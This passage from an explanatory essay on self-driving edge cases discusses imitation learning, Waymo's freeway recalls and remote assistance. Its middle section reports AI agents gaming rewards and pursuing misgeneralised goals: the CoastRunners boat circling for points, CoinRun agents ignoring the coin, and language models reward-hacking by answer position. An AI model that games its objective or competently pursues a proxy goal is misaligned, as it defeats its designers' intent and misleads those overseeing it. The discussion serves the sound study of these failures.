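where δ is the car's distance from the recorded driver's position, κ is how far that driver moved during the step, and Δv is the difference in speed. The three α values are constants, and a crash ends the run with a penalty. The network still learns to copy the driver, but it now does so from positions that it has reached itself. Suppose α₁ is 1 and the driver covers one metre per step while going straight over broken glass. A car that does the same gets the full 1 for the position term, while a car that passes the glass a metre to the side gets about 0.37. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits the method, and that their network sometimes brakes late or overshoots turns.

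Other projects give the human path less weight. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) tries to reduce causal confusion by using perception outputs as a training signal. It reached a success rate of 48.64 per cent on Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated routes. *RAD* (2025) trains in photorealistic reconstructions of real places with rewards for safety, but keeps an imitation term so that the car drives more like a person. It reports a collision rate one-third that of imitation methods.

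Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, started with a vision-language-action model, which is pretrained on images and text and then trained to output driving actions. The model completed none of a benchmark's long simulated routes after imitation alone, and 25 per cent of them after reinforcement learning. The reward was progress along the route, reduced by penalties for infractions such as collisions and running red lights.

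The gain was much smaller on the short routes of Bench2Drive. SimLingo, an imitation-trained model with the same vision-language backbone as one version of CLEAR, succeeded on 67.3 per cent of them, compared with 68.2 per cent for CLEAR. This fits the theory that mistakes accumulate with distance, but the long routes also contain 5 to 21 dangerous situations each. If a car had a 67.3 per cent chance of passing each situation, independent of the others, it would pass five in a row only 14 per cent of the time.

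CLEAR scored higher than SimLingo for giving way (69.0 per cent against 53.3) but lower for traffic signs (67.9 per cent against 82.5). The reason for the lower traffic-sign score is unclear, since the reward penalised running stop signs.

Xiaomi has tried training a driving system inside a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios than an end-to-end baseline, though only in the company's own simulated tests.

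Like labels that leave out punctures, a simulator that leaves them out gives training no way to penalise driving over glass.

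## Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Specification gaming means scoring well on a flawed objective by doing something its designers did not want, such as driving over broken glass because the simulator does not model punctures.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

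A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the feedback in training is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that earns the same reward in training as the intended one, then pursues it competently in situations where the two goals differ.

| Failure | Example | Was the feedback right? | Does the system still act competently? | Reward in the new situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
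| Misperception | A car does not detect a grey rock | Yes | No | Low |
| Specification gaming | The boat in the lagoon | No | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | An agent runs past the coin it should collect | Yes | Yes | Low |

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

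The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent's small lead could easily come from avoiding monsters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible to its own version of the agent, and the agent's reward barely changed.

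"Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit this behaviour. To tell which one the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, although both were trained with the same correct reward.

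The substitute goal doesn't have to match the intended one perfectly in training. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to maximize its reward. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

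### A definition that requires capability

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any trained system, including those that learn without rewards. It occurs in a new situation if

1. the system is capable of achieving the intended goal there,
2. its behaviour does not achieve that goal, and
3. its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

A system is "capable" of a task if engineers could tune it to do the task more quickly than they could train one from scratch. The researchers call this part of the definition provisional.

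In the main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can observe these rewards. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

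They also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near one spot, which was a failure of capability and did it little harm.

A remedy for incompetence can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works and a separate estimate of reward. Improving the model would normally make the system more reliable, but if the reward estimate is biased, the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

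### The bag and the rock

Suppose a car swerves skilfully around an empty paper bag. This behaviour fits the goal "avoid anything taller than 15 cm", but not the intended goal, "avoid what would do harm". To count as goal misgeneralisation, the car must also have been capable of distinguishing bags from rocks. If a few hundred labelled bags would quickly teach it to drive over them, it had that capability, and the swerve is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

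The feedback must also have been correct. If the car learned to swerve around bags by imitating drivers who mistook them for rocks, the fault lies in the specification.

Now suppose another car hits a rock. This could happen in two ways that a passenger could not tell apart. If the sensors recorded nothing, the collision is misperception, because no quick tuning could help. But if the network registered the rock and gave it too little weight, as the networks trained on Waterbirds did with the bird, retraining the last layer would be enough. The car then has the capability, and its driving fits the goal "avoid tall things", so the collision counts as competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

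The line between a shortcut and a misgeneralised goal blurs because Shah and colleagues define a goal as a description of behaviour, which the system need not represent internally. They do require the system to perform nearly as well as possible on a non-trivial task, but many systems meet that condition. They count the pneumonia network as having the goal "detect the hospital", and the husky classifier as having the goal "detect snow". For a classifier, then, the term "goal misgeneralisation" adds little to "shortcut". It is more useful for a system that acts over many steps and gets round obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal.

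Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that a path came from an agent heading for a destination rather than a device following fixed reactions. They tested this on four kinds of artificial path through a grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation becomes intractable in settings as complicated as traffic.

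Even the CoinRun agent may not be a clear case. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent has not learned to prefer the end of the level to the coin, and it would satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition only if quick tuning could teach it to use the coin.

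Armstrong and colleagues cite the Uber crash in Tempe as an example of a car that learned a proxy for its intended goal. It is a poor example by either definition, because neither the unstable labels nor the engineers' decision to delay braking amounts to competent pursuit of another goal.

### Whether misspecification is a separate problem

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, regards misspecification and misgeneralisation as variations of one problem. In both, the designers have failed to convey what they meant, because the data they supplied can be extrapolated in several ways.

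An example from Shah and colleagues supports him. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it which ones she chose. She scores a flight as

−1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 if it flies at night

The assistant looks for any formula that predicts her choices, and happens to find

+1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 if it flies at night

| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
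|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both formulas rank Alice's choice first and also fit her other recorded choice. But if she later chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight at a cost of 3 and a night flight at a cost of 9, she would take the day flight and the assistant would book the night flight. The case doesn't show whether Alice's examples specified her wishes badly or the assistant generalised wrongly from good examples.

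Real systems can be just as ambiguous. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first explain this as misgeneralisation from innocuous questions. They then note that the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the feedback itself may have favoured the bad answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together.

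Armstrong is right about the common cause, but the two failures are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. This variation helped because the reward was correct on every level. Varying the racecourses would not have corrected the boat's behaviour if the game still awarded points for hitting targets.

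### Generating the rival rules and asking a person

Armstrong's proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which extends a concept defined on one set of cases to cases where its usual signs no longer occur together. Aligned AI's benchmark for it, HappyFaces, consists of pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". The designers might want a system that classifies expressions or one that reads words, and the labels fit both.

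A second, unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The software has to use these to produce both classifiers. It can then show a person one picture on which the classifiers disagree, and the person's answer determines which classifier to use for all the others.

DivDis, the method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced, does this with a network that has two or more last layers, called heads. Training minimises

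loss = errors on labelled data + λ × mutual information on unlabelled data

plus an optional term that stops a head from giving every picture the same answer. The first term makes every head fit the labels. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts. Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement, because a rule and its exact opposite disagree about everything while relying on the same feature.

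The software then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the software keeps the head that gets the most right. In tests where a false cue matched the label in every training example, DivDis with 4 such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

DivDis works best on HappyFaces when word and face conflict in about half the unlabelled pictures, because its loss penalises mutual information between the heads. At that rate, the word doesn't help predict the expression, so the correct pair of rules, one for each, has a mutual information of zero. If only one picture in ten is in conflict, the correct pair has a mutual information of about 0.37, compared with 0.69 for two copies of the same rule. Training then penalises the correct pair, and may push the heads towards an odder pair with lower mutual information.

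Aligned AI developed its own methods for such cases. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations. If both classifiers used the word-reading rule, they would score 0.75, because one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. The company's best reported scores were 0.925 when 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures contained conflicts, and 0.903 averaged over conflict rates from 0 to 30 per cent.

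Armstrong and colleagues also applied the company's method, ACE, to CoinRun. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the reward for getting the coin. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, without the person's answer, got it in 65.42 per cent.

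That is an improvement over 59.13 per cent, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE was also proprietary, and its developers tested it themselves.

All these methods need unlabelled data in which the features don't always occur together. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found such methods highly sensitive to the distribution of that data. In the same experiments, producing more than two rival rules did not meaningfully improve results, which is discouraging for a road, where there may be many such rules. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate unlabelled set. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, return to cases where the false cue is present in every labelled example,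 and argue that the correct generalisation is then fundamentally underspecified.

A carmaker has plenty of unlabelled recordings. If they include inflated bags and flat bricks, software might find that "tall" and "harmful" classify these objects differently, and ask an engineer to label one picture of each. But this method, like last-layer retraining, cannot help with a feature that the network does not represent, such as the sharpness of glass.

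### Whether the examples were built to fail

One can object that researchers put the coin at the end of every level, and that a designer who wanted the agent to collect coins would have moved them around. The fixes seem to support this objection. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

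Shah and colleagues largely concede the point. They say they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice, and they call for work that measures this. They also reply that the agent that followed its misleading partner was not designed to fail. It came from another project that aimed to get agents to learn from others.

Varying the training levels does not always fix the problem so easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Designers also have to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels automatically can help. The method favours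 levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs past coins has high regret on levels where the coin is not at the end, so those levels come up more often, provided the program that generates levels can produce them.

Brown and Young (2026) ran the most systematic experiment so far, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some with a second object as a later goal. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do when, say, a red ring and a black cross were both present. Still, each agent's choices were consistent enough to be predicted from a single score for each object. The scores identified the preferred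 object in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to set them.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Engineers therefore cannot assume that agents will always favour the same feature. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second goal did not share the relevant feature. Brown and Young developed a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history, which would be valuable if it worked outside mazes. They deliberately used a simple setting, so their results do not measure how common the problem is in practice.

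Language models show similar behaviour. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data they had not trained on. The experiment is a text analogue of CoinRun and is equally artificial.

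*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow subject makes a language model behave badly on many others. This happens in models people use, but the training data in such experiments often consist of harmful advice. When the feedback itself is bad, the case differs from the coin example, in which the system learned the wrong goal from correct feedback.

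## Fixing edge cases one at a time, and falling back when unsure

Engineers rarely know in advance which unintended rule a driving network has learned. But they can use a repair cycle: wait for the rule to cause a failure, collect or simulate similar cases, retrain the network on them, test it, and release the new software to the fleet.

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described an early version of this process at the ScaledML conference in 2020. Tesla's network had trouble with stop signs half hidden behind leaves. Engineers trained a small, rough detector for such signs and sent it to customers' cars, which uploaded a picture whenever the detector's score was high. People labelled the pictures, and the engineers added the useful ones to the training data.

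Even a poor detector makes this search far more efficient. Suppose the fleet passes 10 million stop signs a day, and one in 1,000 is half hidden. If the detector catches half of those and wrongly flags one in 500 of the others, the cars upload about 25,000 pictures, of which 5,000 are useful. A random sample of 25,000 signs would contain about 25. But the detector also misses 5,000 half-hidden signs, which are probably the hardest to see, and the engineers never receive pictures of them.

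Someone also has to think of what to search for. Karpathy said in a 2021 talk that Tesla had built one of its datasets using 221 triggers, conditions that make a car upload a clip. Some triggers, such as a disagreement between two sensors, are general enough to find problems that nobody has named, though that one can't find a mistake that both sensors share.

Retraining can also damage behaviour that used to work, so engineers have to rerun the old tests alongside the new ones. Waymo says its school-bus recall followed a software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions.

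The cycle is slow if every kind of edge case needs its own repair. In the earlier example with a heavy tail, 10,000 relatively common kinds of event caused a third of all encounters with edge cases, and more than a million rarer kinds caused the rest. Repairing 1,000 of the common kinds would deal with only about 3 per cent of encounters. The real figure could be much higher, because repairs often help with similar cases too. It depends on whether the network learns "closed lane" from its new examples, or only "closed lane with this arrangement of cones".

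### Simulated edge cases

A simulator can supply cases that the fleet has never recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as camera images and lidar readings. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video worlds. Engineers can alter a scene by describing the change in words, moving the other road users, or making the car take a different path. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and a flooded street with floating furniture.

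Genie 3 can simulate an elephant even if no Waymo car has ever met one, because it learned from a very large collection of videos, and elephants are common in videos. The simulator therefore transfers knowledge from one set of recordings to another. This is a real gain, because the car can practise braking for an elephant without anyone having to find one on a road. Teaching the car about something missing from the simulator's own training data seems harder.

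The lidar readings are less certain because ordinary videos contain none. Waymo trains the model further on its own data to generate them. The readings are probably good for an elephant, which is large and solid. For a sheet of clear plastic, the model has to infer how the laser pulses would behave from the objects that Waymo's cars have scanned, and a mistake would teach the car to expect echoes that a real sheet does not return.

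A video also rarely shows what hitting an object would do. A model trained on millions of clips may produce a convincing plastic bag that flutters as a car passes, but the clips seldom show whether a bag contained a brick. Engineers can specify that one simulated bag is empty and another is full, and penalise the car for hitting the full one, but then the knowledge of harm comes from the engineers. If both bags look the same in the simulator, the car still cannot learn to tell them apart.

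Simulation is most useful for varying a case that engineers already know about. Twenty arrangements of cones, ten kinds of lighting and ten traffic patterns make 2,000 scenes, more than a fleet might record in months. Some of these scenes would distinguish between rules that give the same answer on ordinary recordings. But if engineers use the same simulator for training and testing, any mistake in it affects both, and the car can pass the test because of the mistake. Waymo's announcement gave examples but no measurement of how much the simulated scenes reduced failures on real roads.

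### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2025 Waymo's robotaxis began driving on freeways around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Within six months they were driving into construction zones, and Waymo publicly went through successive rounds of fixes. The main record of the first rounds is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
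|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix: cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Limits on freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Freeway pause from 19 May, then a recall and new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight, in closed lanes | A change on 6 November to where the cars could drive |
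| 9 November | Three more, in lanes closed with cones | Further limits on 10 and 11 November, then a second recall |

The cars kept driving at speed in the closed lanes. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one in May, said it sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Police chased the car before it left the freeway.

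Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June according to the recall report, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. The earlier date may refer to the first cars and the later one to the wider service.

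On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave both dates (Associated Press, 2026). On 11 November, it banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

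On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The freeway filing lists the incidents from October onwards. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings, adds that patrol cars or construction vehicles marked some of the closures. If the DMV's date and the filing's dates are both right, the three cars of 9 November were different from the three near Burlingame. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

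Press reports give two sizes for the recalls because the recalls covered different sets of vehicles. The June recall covered the 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Each November recall covered 4,488 cars, which Rivers describes as the whole driverless fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for November, probably by repeating June's figure. The difference of 617 may not be the number of sixth-generation cars, since Waymo may also have added or retired older ones.

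Neither figure measures how often the software fails. All the recalled cars had the defect because they ran the same software, but the June report lists only 13 incidents and mentions "other events" without counting them.

### What the filings leave unknown

The June report attributes the incursions to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 100 to entering a closed lane and 30 to staying close behind a braking lorry. If the perception software puts the probability that the next lane is closed at 0.2, the expected penalty for entering it is only 20, so the car moves over. Better recognition could raise the probability to 0.9 and the expected penalty to 90. Doubling the penalty for closed lanes, with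 the probability still at 0.2, would raise the expected penalty to 40. Either change would keep the car out of the lane, so engineers could not tell from a successful repair which part had been wrong.

The report has a separate field for the cause, and Waymo left it blank. An earlier version dated 17 June, also published by NHTSA, gives no cause either and describes the remedy only in general terms. In May the company had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address "the root causes". By 2 July its cars were back on freeways and the field was still blank. Waymo may have found the causes without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check.

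We therefore cannot tell from the record what rule the software had learned. It may have treated cones as objects to avoid hitting, rather than treating a row of cones as a boundary. Both rules lead to the same driving where cones stand close together, because a car cannot pass between them without hitting one. On a freeway the gaps can be longer than a car, so a network with the first rule could drive through them. The incidents of 18 May are consistent with this, but also with a network that recognized the boundary and crossed it to avoid something it rated as worse. The April incidents involved signs at ramps, so they may have had a different cause.

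*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing, which describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This description emphasises recognition more than the June report did, but still leaves out which closures the cars failed to recognise and why.

The other November recall involved a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a police officer in May. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep following a command while the person who gave it was out of sight. Training on more pictures of police officers would not have fixed this, because the car had already recognised both the officer and the signal.

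The June repair clearly did not solve the problem, but it may have made incursions rarer. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August and added freeways in Austin in September, so its cars may have been passing many more closures by October. Judging the repair would require the rate of incursions per closure encountered, which the filings do not include.

Engineers could also use such a figure to judge how hard the test step is. If the repaired software wrongly entered one closure in 1,000 and the fleet passed 300 closures a day, it would enter one about every three days. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, engineers would need the fleet to pass about 30,000 closures without entering one, which would take 100 days at that pace. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the update. Simulated closures can make up the shortfall, but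 only if they are hard in the same ways as real ones.

### Keeping the car out of difficult places

A company does not have to get every case right if it can keep its cars away from the cases they handle badly. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive, which can include roads, weather, speeds and times of day. California's DMV enlarged Waymo's approved area in the north of the state on 21 November 2025, and Waymo's filing with the state's utilities regulator includes a map of the area.

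A ban on all freeways is easy to apply because freeways are on the map, so the car does not have to recognise a cone. A limit such as "avoid closed lanes" is much harder to enforce because the company needs to know where the closures are. Waymo's change of 6 November was meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered closed lanes three days later. NHTSA (2026) describes Waymo's interim response to flooding as tighter weather limits and updated maps, which likewise depend on predicting where water will collect.

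Public officials can sometimes supply the missing information. Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary and require its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The company must also answer their calls within 30 seconds. An electronic boundary would help with a fire that lasts for hours. But a car on a freeway at 65 mph travels more than two miles in two minutes, so it could reach a sudden closure before the instruction arrived.

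Limits also have drawbacks. A car kept off freeways takes longer on some trips and spends more time among pedestrians and at junctions. Whether this makes passengers and others safer overall depends on how the car's safety record on those streets compares with its record on freeways.

### Stopping and asking a person

When a car can't handle something within its operating limits, it can slow down, pull over or stop. It can also contact a remote assistant, a person who sees the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo's assistants do not normally steer the car. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

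In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If that number had stayed the same, there would have been one assistant for every 64 of the 4,488 cars recalled in November. Such ratios work only if most cars need no help at any given moment.

That condition failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm before going. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

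A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 8,400 an hour. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each send one request an hour uses little more than a third of that capacity. If a power cut then makes 800 of the cars send a request every three minutes, those cars alone send 16,000 an hour, and the queue grows by at least 7,600 an hour. Doubling the staff would not be enough, because they could answer 16,800 requests an hour, while the whole fleet, including the other 2,200 cars, would send 18,200.

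The stopped cars were the hazard, because they blocked junctions that other drivers, and possibly fire engines, needed. One car waiting at a dark signal would have been a minor nuisance, so engineers who test the fallback one car at a time can miss its worst effect. After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the number of questions the cars send, but makes them more dependent on their own decisions.

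Asking also takes time. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. It has to detect the problem early enough to slow down or wait somewhere safe, and a freeway lane is rarely a safe place to wait. The answer can also be wrong, as it was when an assistant told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals.

### When asking for help is enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell examined what a system can guarantee if it may consult a person. At each step the system receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible mistake. The system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all steps.

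The product matters because small risks accumulate. A system with a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step looks almost perfect on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps is about 0.37. Ordinary trial-and-error learning is unsuitable because it has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in general, a system must either keep asking its mentor for help at a rate that never falls towards zero or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then proved that, under certain assumptions, the system can ask on a proportion of steps that approaches zero as the number of steps grows, while the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's also approaches zero.

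One assumption is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a system could learn if no mistake were irreversible. Another is that advice carries over between similar inputs. Write x for the current input, x′ for an earlier one, m for the mentor's choice of action and μ for the payoff. The assumption is that

μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Reusing the mentor's advice from a similar situation adds only a little risk, and the constant L limits how fast that risk grows with the distance between the two situations.

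The algorithm estimates what the mentor would do and improves this estimate by asking the mentor at random times. Before acting on the estimate, it looks for a sufficiently similar input on which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if there is none. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the guarantee to systems whose actions affect what they encounter next, such as self-driving cars.

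The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a system that consults someone who drives over broken glass may learn to do the same. It also depends on the mentor answering before the system has to act, which did not happen in San Francisco.

The similarity assumption is the hardest to satisfy on a road. Suppose the sensor readings for an empty bag and a bag containing a lump of concrete are only 0.01 apart. The mentor would drive over the first and brake for the second. If driving over the concrete adds 0.5 to the risk of catastrophe, L must be at least 50. To keep the added risk below 0.001, the car could reuse advice only from inputs within 0.00002 of the current one, so it would ask the mentor about almost every bag.

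The number of questions can also grow very quickly as the input gets more complex. If two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each situation, and each answer applies throughout a square of side 0.1, then 100 answers cover every situation. With ten numbers, it takes ten billion. A camera picture has millions of numbers, so the car needs a short description of it that keeps whatever affects the risk. Learning such a description is the original problem of learning the intended concept.

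If a car could recognise exactly which situations were new, asking about them would take little work. In the heavy-tailed example, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles meets a new kind of edge case about every 790 miles. At two million miles a week, that means about 2,500 questions, or 15 an hour. But if the detector also raised one false alarm every ten miles, the fleet would send another 200,000 questions a week. The detectors of unfamiliar objects described earlier are still unreliable in varied conditions. They also wouldn't flag a closed freeway lane, because cones are familiar objects, so nothing would have triggered a question from a car that had failed to recognise the closure.

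Trinh, Nguyen and Plaut found a similar problem when they let the CoinRun agent ask for help. Asking consistently improved its performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. That state apparently contained no information about the coin, so the agent did not treat a coin in an unusual place as unfamiliar.

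## Whether general knowledge supplies the missing concepts

A driver who has never seen a bag of wet sand in the road may still steer around one, because it sags and doesn't move in the wind, which suggests that it is heavy. A car with the same general knowledge could cope with many edge cases that its engineers never collected.

Melanie Mitchell's writing supports an argument that trained systems lack the core knowledge of objects, causes and other minds that people use to handle rare cases. These cases are too numerous to list, so systems without this knowledge remain brittle, meaning that they can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from their training data.

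### Mitchell's premises

Koopman's reasons for expecting a heavy tail make the premise about the number of rare cases hard to dispute. Xu and colleagues sorted Waymo's unusual driving scenes into eleven categories, such as cut-ins and foreign object debris, and still needed one called "Others". But a car can sometimes handle a case that nobody listed, for example by stopping for anything tall.

According to the second premise, a driver uses core knowledge of objects to infer that a fluttering bag is light, and core knowledge of other minds to expect a child to follow a football. Mitchell adds that people can notice when they don't know enough. A driver who cannot identify an object slows down and looks again.

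These abilities do not make people reliable. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla inserted into the scan. The radiologists knew what a gorilla looks like, but they were looking for something else. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same stopped school bus that a Waymo car passed.

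The third premise, that trained systems lack core knowledge, is now the most dated. In her 2020 article, Mitchell noted that researchers still disagreed about whether more data or bigger networks would fix brittleness. She discussed the question again with the mathematician Steven Strogatz in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* in July 2026. About five years earlier, she had told him that machines could not transfer their skill to anything they had not been trained on. Her example was a game-playing program that had to learn the game again if someone moved the paddle a few pixels.

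She now says she never imagined that training on human language and images could achieve so much. She also finds it hard to define transfer for a model "trained on everything", since nobody outside the company that built it knows which problems resemble its training data. She still thinks these systems work very differently from people, and warns about performance without competence, as when a student memorises a solution but cannot solve a slightly different problem.

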